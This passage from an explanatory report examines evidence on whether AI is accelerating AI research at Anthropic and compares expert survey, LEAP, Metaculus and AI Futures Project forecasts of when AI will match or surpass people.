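Labour includes work by both people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing power available for experiments. A company that doubles both makes progress twice as fast, but doubling only labour speeds up progress by 46 per cent. To double the pace through labour alone, the company would need about 3.5 times as much.

This greatly weakens the feedback loop, because with a fixed amount of computing power, software that is twice as efficient no longer doubles the pace of research. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.22 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times, and r would need to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. The real effect is probably smaller, because more efficient software also lets many experiments run on less computing power. But the calculation shows how two people with the same estimate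 of r could disagree about whether an explosion is possible.

METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that experiments already limited progress so tightly in 2026 that extra research labour was useless. The finding is much weaker evidence about later years. METR isn't confident even about the 12 months, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

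Tadepalli's argument is harder to answer. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a company also uses chips for experiments that never become a finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, he argues, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the resulting progress is due to the chips. He calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If labour and R&D compute grew in proportion, labour accounts for 55 per cent of their joint effect under the formula, so AI's share is 55 per cent of 80 per cent, or 44 per cent.

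Tadepalli's version is more useful for predicting the future, because making chips is slow physical work, and a company can't double its supply simply by improving its software. One could still fairly credit AI with the whole increase, since Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying.

### Who chooses what to try

Another doubt concerns research judgement, or knowing which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish likewise takes METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help. That fits the models' failure to design useful tests for METR and the trouble OpenAI's agents had with longer research tasks.

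If people have to do part of the work at the old speed, that part limits the whole. Suppose a fraction f of a project becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If judgement takes a fifth of researchers' time, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI makes everything else instantaneous. If AI makes the other four fifths of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast.

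METR's study shows that the objection about research judgement is weaker than it first appears, though it doesn't show that AI has good judgement. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace while people were still choosing most of the experiments. A fivefold ceiling would leave plenty of room for further acceleration before judgement became the limit, although each step towards it would be harder than the last. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

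### Easy marking and a slow start

The index consists mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, which are the easiest to train models on. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Epoch AI had earlier looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of it in three. These were its own index, METR's time horizon and a measure built from mathematics benchmarks, so all three lean towards work with checkable answers.

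METR's public evidence does not rebut this objection, and METR accepts it by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The evidence therefore does not show that Claude was becoming a better lawyer or diplomat at twice the old rate. The objection matters less for recursive self-improvement, because AI research is itself partly checkable. An index that favours checkable tasks may be a reasonable guide to the skills that speed up AI research, though it would not measure the ability to choose a good research question.

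The baseline is a more difficult problem. METR also raises the possibility that Anthropic improved unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, gives this some support. Possible explanations are that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the whole gap came from a distorted baseline, the earlier rate would have to be wrong by about a third.

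Before METR's report, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had considered several explanations for Claude Mythos Preview's high scores other than an acceleration. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one round of training. METR's evidence weakens the fluke explanation, because several later models continued the faster trend, and the computing power explanation, because METR checked the growth of training compute. It doesn't rule out catching up, since a company that has been behind can improve quickly for a year by adopting what others already know, then slow down once it catches up.

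The errors could also be in the opposite direction. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again and notes that index scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

### A faster loop or a self-sustaining one

In September 2026 Cunningham and others found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. A doubled pace two months later is compatible with that finding. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a laboratory. Progress speeds up, but if r is low, the remaining ideas get harder to find more quickly than the AI improves, and the pace falls back unless people automate more tasks or buy more chips. If r is high, each improvement is enough to bring about the next. Progress could look almost the same in both cases for the first year.

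Distinguishing them requires knowing how much research effort Anthropic added, including effort from AI, and how much software progress that effort produced. METR saw data on both that the public has not seen. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r and on the supply of computing power, and one measured speed-up isn't enough to determine either.

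The strongest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be a company whose research kept accelerating after its staff and computing power stopped growing. No company has tried this, since they are all still buying chips as quickly as they can. The study also covers only Anthropic. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can do deep learning research by March 2028, but no outsider has published a comparable measurement of how much OpenAI's models are speeding up its research.

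## Group forecasts: how the date moves when the definition includes physical work

Several organisations have asked large groups to estimate when AI will surpass people. The answers range from 2028 to 2098, partly because the groups were asked about different events. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks AI researchers about machines that can do every task, including physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asks a panel about non-physical work only. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about general AI, only one of which requires the system to control a robot.

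The difference between a forecast that includes physical work and one that doesn't is not a reliable measure of the delay due to robots, because the questions and the people answering them differ in too many other ways.

### Every task, better and more cheaply

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part. The team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about danger. Almost all the questions were the same as in earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

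The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In the wording that *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what would be feasible whether or not companies adopt it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so software that reasoned better than every scientist but couldn't do physical work wouldn't count as HLMI.

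Each respondent pairs three years with probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, using judgement in both steps. AI Impacts' usual headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent, which can differ from the middle respondent's view. If three people gave HLMI chances of 90, 30 and 30 per cent by 2040, the average would be 50 per cent and the group's date would be 2040, although two of the three thought HLMI unlikely by then.

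The table shows the dates from the last three survey rounds. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | HLMI | All occupations automatable | Difference |
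|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the HLMI date was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was only about 18 years away. (Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

All three revisions since 2016 brought the date closer. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise now, so a long run in one direction would suggest that researchers were reacting too slowly to progress. But three revisions are not many, and the group of respondents changed each time.

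### Why jobs got a later date than tasks

The table's third column comes from a second version of the question, in which AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but in 2024 it was 56 years later.

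Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why it is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. The order of the questions may also matter. People who get the occupation version first estimate when several specific jobs will be automated, including one they expect to be among the last. Thinking about that job may lead them to give a later date than people who read "every task" and picture ordinary ones.

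Both versions include physical work, so whether the machine needs a body doesn't explain the 56-year difference between them. Since a change of wording can move the forecast by half a century, a ten-year difference between two surveys is poor evidence of how much requiring physical work changes the date.

### Laundry before mathematics

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do individual tasks, and readers can compare these forecasts with what has happened since. In the 2016 round, researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker by about 2022. They expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and until about 2059 to routinely prove, without human help, theorems good enough for top journals.

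The forecasters wrongly expected robots to manage household chores before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. In 2026, Figure's humanoids still failed at nearly half of their chores in unfamiliar homes. Judging by its FrontierMath score, GPT-6 Astra could almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants by then, about 25 years earlier than forecast. It had also settled a few open Erdős problems, though perhaps not routinely.

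This makes the HLMI dates harder to interpret. In 2016, researchers expected machines to fold laundry long before doing research mathematics. They put surgery, which takes both judgement and dexterity, at about 2053, also before research mathematics. If they thought some of the last tasks to be automated would be intellectual, removing physical work from the definition might hardly have changed their HLMI date. Researchers who have since seen software prove theorems while robots struggle to handle dishes may well think differently.

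The 2023 survey included several milestones that don't require a body. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50 per cent chance by 2028 of AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, and of AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. Agents that can finish about half of METR's week-long software tasks can probably do both already. Whether AI has reached a third milestone, writing a song that people couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new release, depends much more on who is listening.

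### LEAP: non-physical work only

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes.

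In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
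- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work.

This definition doesn't require a robot, but the software must beat nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, including law, finance and design. A system that was superhuman in all of them except law would fail. This standard is higher than that of the Remote Labor Index, which measures whether software can match one competent freelancer.

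The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The institute then asked experts to assume that it would and to name the year, and the median answer was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, multiply the two probabilities:

chance of AGI by year t = 0.8 × chance of AGI by year t, if it arrives before 2100

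The experts' conditional forecast gives a 50 per cent chance by 2050, which multiplied by 0.8 is an overall chance of only 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 2050 figure and the 75 per cent forecast for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The same calculation moves the date for a 25 per cent chance from 2039 to about 2042.

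These figures are approximate because chances don't rise in a straight line between two dates. They also combine the median answers to two separate questions, so they may not match any single expert's view.

The question's wording may push the forecast date back further. The institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the system appears if they argue about whether it meets the standard. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises LEAP for a question of this form, though a comment there points out that asking people to predict what others will say can encourage more honest answers.

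### How the panel's forecasts have fared

LEAP is too new for anyone to know whether its long-range forecasts are accurate, but AI has already overtaken or nearly overtaken some of its short-range ones. In the same survey, the panel predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, at an 80 per cent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Other reports put it at about four hours, which would already exceed both predictions.)

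The median expert expected an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised a solution, and one early success doesn't prove that 30 per cent was unreasonable. But anyone who gave a 30 per cent chance by 2040 must have thought success by the end of 2026 very unlikely.

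An older tournament by the same institute had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of the gold-level performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while specialists in the field had given it 8.6 per cent.

LEAP's members have changed their forecasts only slightly in response to events. The institute asks them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

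All these forecasts underestimated progress, which is some reason to think 2057 is too late. However, they were about mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, and LEAP's definition of AGI also covers law, where models have done far worse. A panel could underestimate progress in programming and still be right that the last few desk jobs will take decades.

### Metaculus and the model Ferrari

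Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast whenever they like. Its easier question is about a "weakly general" AI system, a single program that can do everything on a short list. In the criteria of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
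- score at least 90 per cent on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- do as well as a good American school student on a university entrance exam in mathematics, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all the rooms in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also score highly on a large set of exam questions and on programming problems. Finally, when connected to suitable robotic actuators and given the instructions, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or something equivalent.

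In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The table compares these forecasts with earlier ones.

| Reading | Weakly general | General, with robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
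| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |

The August 2025 figures come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The October 2025 figures come from a later copy of the first, easier question, which Anthony (2020) wrote. For the general system, a copy archived by Longterm Wiki gives a March 2026 forecast of September 2032.

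The passing of time can explain why the date for the easier definition moved 16 months later during a year of rapid progress. In August 2025 forecasters thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the weakly general system would arrive by early January 2026. When it didn't, they had to spread their probability over the years that remained. Half of the remaining 75 per cent is 37.5, so the new median would be at the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast (25 plus 37.5). That point was roughly halfway between the old median of April 2027 and the old 75 per cent date of June 2030, or around November 2028. The median forecast made in July 2026 was a few months earlier than that, so the 16-month delay doesn't show that forecasters thought AI was slowing down.

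### What the robot adds to the gap

The robot is only one of several differences between the two definitions, so the gap of four years and two months is not an estimate of how long the robot alone will take. The two-hour Turing test with hostile judges is also probably much harder than the old chatbot contest. If forecasters expected software to pass that test only in 2031, the robot would account for less than two years of the gap.

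The robot requirement could also account for more than the whole gap between the two dates. The easier question has requirements that the harder one doesn't, including a limit of ten university entrance exams in the system's training data. A current model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, however good it is at mathematics. If forecasters expect this limit to delay the weakly general system, they might have given the general system a date before August 2028 if its definition hadn't included the robot.

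A longer list of requirements also tends to delay the date. Suppose the Turing test and the model car each had an independent 50 per cent chance of success by 2030. The chance of both by then would be 25 per cent, so the median date for achieving both would be later than 2030, even though the median date for each alone was 2030.

Assembling a model car is a hard test of dexterity because many small parts must fit precisely, and Astra could seldom fit even one puzzle piece into its slot. But it is a single job at a table, and a fixed pair of arms might do it without walking, lifting anything heavy or working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Metaculus's date for general AI could therefore come long before robots can do the physical work in AI Impacts' definition.

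*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly notes that Metaculus's definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. On the other hand, slow progress in robotics could make meeting the definition harder than building AI that does remote jobs or helps with research. So the first software to outdo people at intellectual work might not be the first to meet Metaculus's criteria.

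### A later date without the body

LEAP's forecast is later than AI Impacts', although their definitions would suggest the opposite. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and its unconditional median is about 2057. AI Impacts' HLMI includes all physical work and has a stricter cost limit, but its date is 2042. LEAP's experts had also seen 16 more months of progress when they answered.

A few other differences help explain this. LEAP requires one commercial system to beat top professionals, whereas HLMI could involve many specialised machines that only have to beat human workers. LEAP also counts the milestone as reached only once its panellists agree, and it allows for a war or another disaster that stops AI research, while AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues. The respondents differ too, since the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers as well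 as AI specialists. But the forecast from AI Impacts' question about occupations is 2098, so which of the two forecasts is earlier depends on which AI Impacts wording one uses.

Two groups can give very different forecasts even when they use the same definition. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition of AGI in 2022 gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance by 2048. Three years later, Metaculus users thought there was a 75 per cent chance by December 2041. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, which probably explains part of the difference. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

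The most recent poll, which used a definition with no physical work, produced an even earlier date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said AGI already existed, another 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent expected it in three to five years, which puts the median between about 2029 and 2031. The sample is small, and matching a well-trained person is much easier than beating the top tenth of every profession, so the poll doesn't show that removing the body brings AGI forward by decades.

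### Old answers and uncertain expertise

All three main forecasts predate the most impressive results of 2026. AI Impacts' respondents answered when METR's best estimate of a model's 50 per cent time horizon was about 40 minutes. By the time the survey was published, that estimate had risen to about a working week. LEAP's survey and Metaculus's July reading are more recent, but both came before GPT-6 Astra and the proofs of the Navier–Stokes breakdown and the Riemann Hypothesis. Many of the same forecasters might give earlier dates now.

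The response rate for AI Impacts' survey fell from 15 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. One reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results objected in a comment that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the related concern that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

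AI Impacts has good answers to some of this. In 2023 about 95 per cent of the people who began the survey finished it, so few people dropped out after seeing what it was about. The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for that would make the date earlier. The survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Employees of these companies have seen more of the newest models than most academics have, but they have a financial interest in believing their products will succeed.

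Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might not produce a good forecast. A researcher may know how to train a language model but have no special insight into economics, robotics or the speed of progress 20 years from now. The specialists surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry decades before software could compete with the best mathematics students. Grace says people should treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

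Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions about world politics, many of which have answers within months or a few years. Those records show skill at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, but nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AGI. A group's median also has no single argument behind it for readers to check, whereas the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil give detailed arguments for particular dates.

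A better survey could directly measure how much including physical work changes the forecast. AI Impacts already gives different wordings to randomly chosen respondents, so it could ask half of them about every task and the other half about every task that a worker can do through a computer. If the rest of the question stayed the same, the difference between the two groups' dates would show how many years researchers think physical work adds.

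## 2027 or 2040: the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil

Small forecasting teams can explain their dates in much more detail than is possible in a survey. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously worked at Epoch AI, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

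Erdil and Kokotajlo have disagreed for years. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion in which he expected to wait about three times as long as Ajeya Cotra, who expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo. But 2027 and 2040 are dates for different events, so the two men now disagree by less than the thirteen-year gap suggests.

### Three milestones for software

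The AI Futures Project defines its first two milestones by which employees an AI company could do without. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call an AI an Automated Coder if a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is harder to build. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

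The third milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team's November update says that TED-AI could automate all white-collar work, so none of the three milestones needs a robot, even though the update drops the word "cognitive", which might suggest that TED-AI has to do surgery and plumbing.

A SAR has to be superhuman in only one profession, so it might still be bad at law, for example. The team expects TED-AI to follow fairly soon, because a SAR would speed up the research needed to fix its other weaknesses.

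### How the dates moved

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Many readers took the title as the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and the median can differ a lot. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though she thinks AI will probably take longer.

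Co-author Scott Alexander wrote at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

The table shows how the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have moved since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
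|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a Guardian report, gave the team's new date for superintelligence as 2034.

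Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who objected to METR's 50 per cent standard, treated the change as a vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his description of the scenario as "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said AGI was not coming in 2027. He was right that the story's precise detail made it seem better supported than it was. But he also cited Kokotajlo as now agreeing that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, a view Kokotajlo did not hold for long.

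In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again, mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than it had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole revision. His new threshold was a reasonable judgement, but nobody can observe which time horizon is long enough to replace a company's engineers.

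The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives 10th and 90th percentile dates for Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's are January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's are June 2027 and October 2070. On Lifland's range, neither 2028 nor 2045 would be very surprising.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of research at Anthropic.

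### From METR's figures to 1.7

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the underlying rates on Anthropic's capabilities index as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. Lifland and his co-authors conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives the same answer:

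1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The rounded figure of 2 gives a similar result. If the pace would have been 1.2 without AI and is 2 with it, AI has multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67.

The estimate of 1.72 for AI's contribution is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would make AI's contribution 1.24 or 2.6 if its share stayed at 80 per cent. If AI accounts for only 44 per cent of the acceleration, because the rest came from extra chips for experiments, its contribution falls from 1.72 to 1.4. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

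Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, during the year.

When a measurement and a model disagree this much, either could be wrong. METR's study was careful, but its estimate of AI's share was a guess, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it. The low end of METR's range, 1.24, is within what Greenblatt had expected. The result is therefore a good reason to expect SAR sooner, but a forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should probably revise their estimate only part of the way towards it.

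The team also calculates that an AI research speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August it had judged that real progress was only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, with the speed-up of AI research well behind the other measures. But progress still looks slow on METR's scale of task lengths. According to Naam, the original scenario had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months, whereas Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's capabilities index that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

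### Six ways to reach a date

Lifland and his co-authors used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
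| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | during 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The team calls research judgement "research taste". The September date accounts for uncertainty about the method's inputs, but the July date does not. Neither date includes any further speedup in progress from AI.

The last method, the filtered model, uses the AI Futures Model to simulate many possible futures, each with different values for unknown quantities such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves. The team kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution to progress in November 2026 matched METR's figures. Half of those simulations reach SAR by February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, that date moved later because many of the very fast simulations no longer fit.

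If AI's research judgement is still poor, the simulations that passed this filter may have matched 1.7 for the wrong reason. In a typical one, AI had the research judgement of a middling human researcher by September 2026. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the team, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff thought none of the designs were useful.

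The team doesn't yet know why its original model was wrong, and says its analysis of the error is highly preliminary. That is a reason to be cautious about February 2027 in particular, because the filtered model has the same structure that failed to predict METR's result.

### One extrapolation step by step

A method from the August update is simple enough to work through by hand. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

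months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The next table changes only the uplift in August 2026.

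| Uplift in August 2026 | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper end of a METR study's estimates | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figure was too low, partly because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. But choosing one over the other moves the date by only 20 months, because repeated doubling quickly makes up for a low starting point.

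The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move from May 2028 to early 2030. He started with the doubling time implied by Anthropic's survey answers, then lengthened it to five months because other researchers he respects thought the true growth was slower. If staff exaggerate by the same factor in every survey, the growth rate may still be about right. But if staff became more enthusiastic as the tools improved, the survey would overstate growth.

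### Are the methods independent?

The six methods give similar dates, but they share much of their information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used different information. The team describes the research-judgement method as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It relies on the recent rate of progress that METR measured at Anthropic, while the filtered model relies on METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to that progress. The productivity gains and one version of the calculation per index point both come from Anthropic's staff. The other version of that calculation assumes that all the speed-up happened in the past 12 months.

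The automation levels also come from Anthropic. In September the company said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and that Anthropic's own models had made the ratings. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if better software can sustain the feedback on its own, so the model can't be evidence that software will do this.

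If Anthropic's recent progress came mostly from catching up with its rivals, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason. The six dates are better understood as different interpretations of one company's unusual year than as independent forecasts.

The August update had used more varied evidence. Kokotajlo based his dates for an Automated Coder on METR's time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers. Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging, though they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing beliefs. METR's result still surprised them less than three months later.

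### Where Erdil disagrees

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

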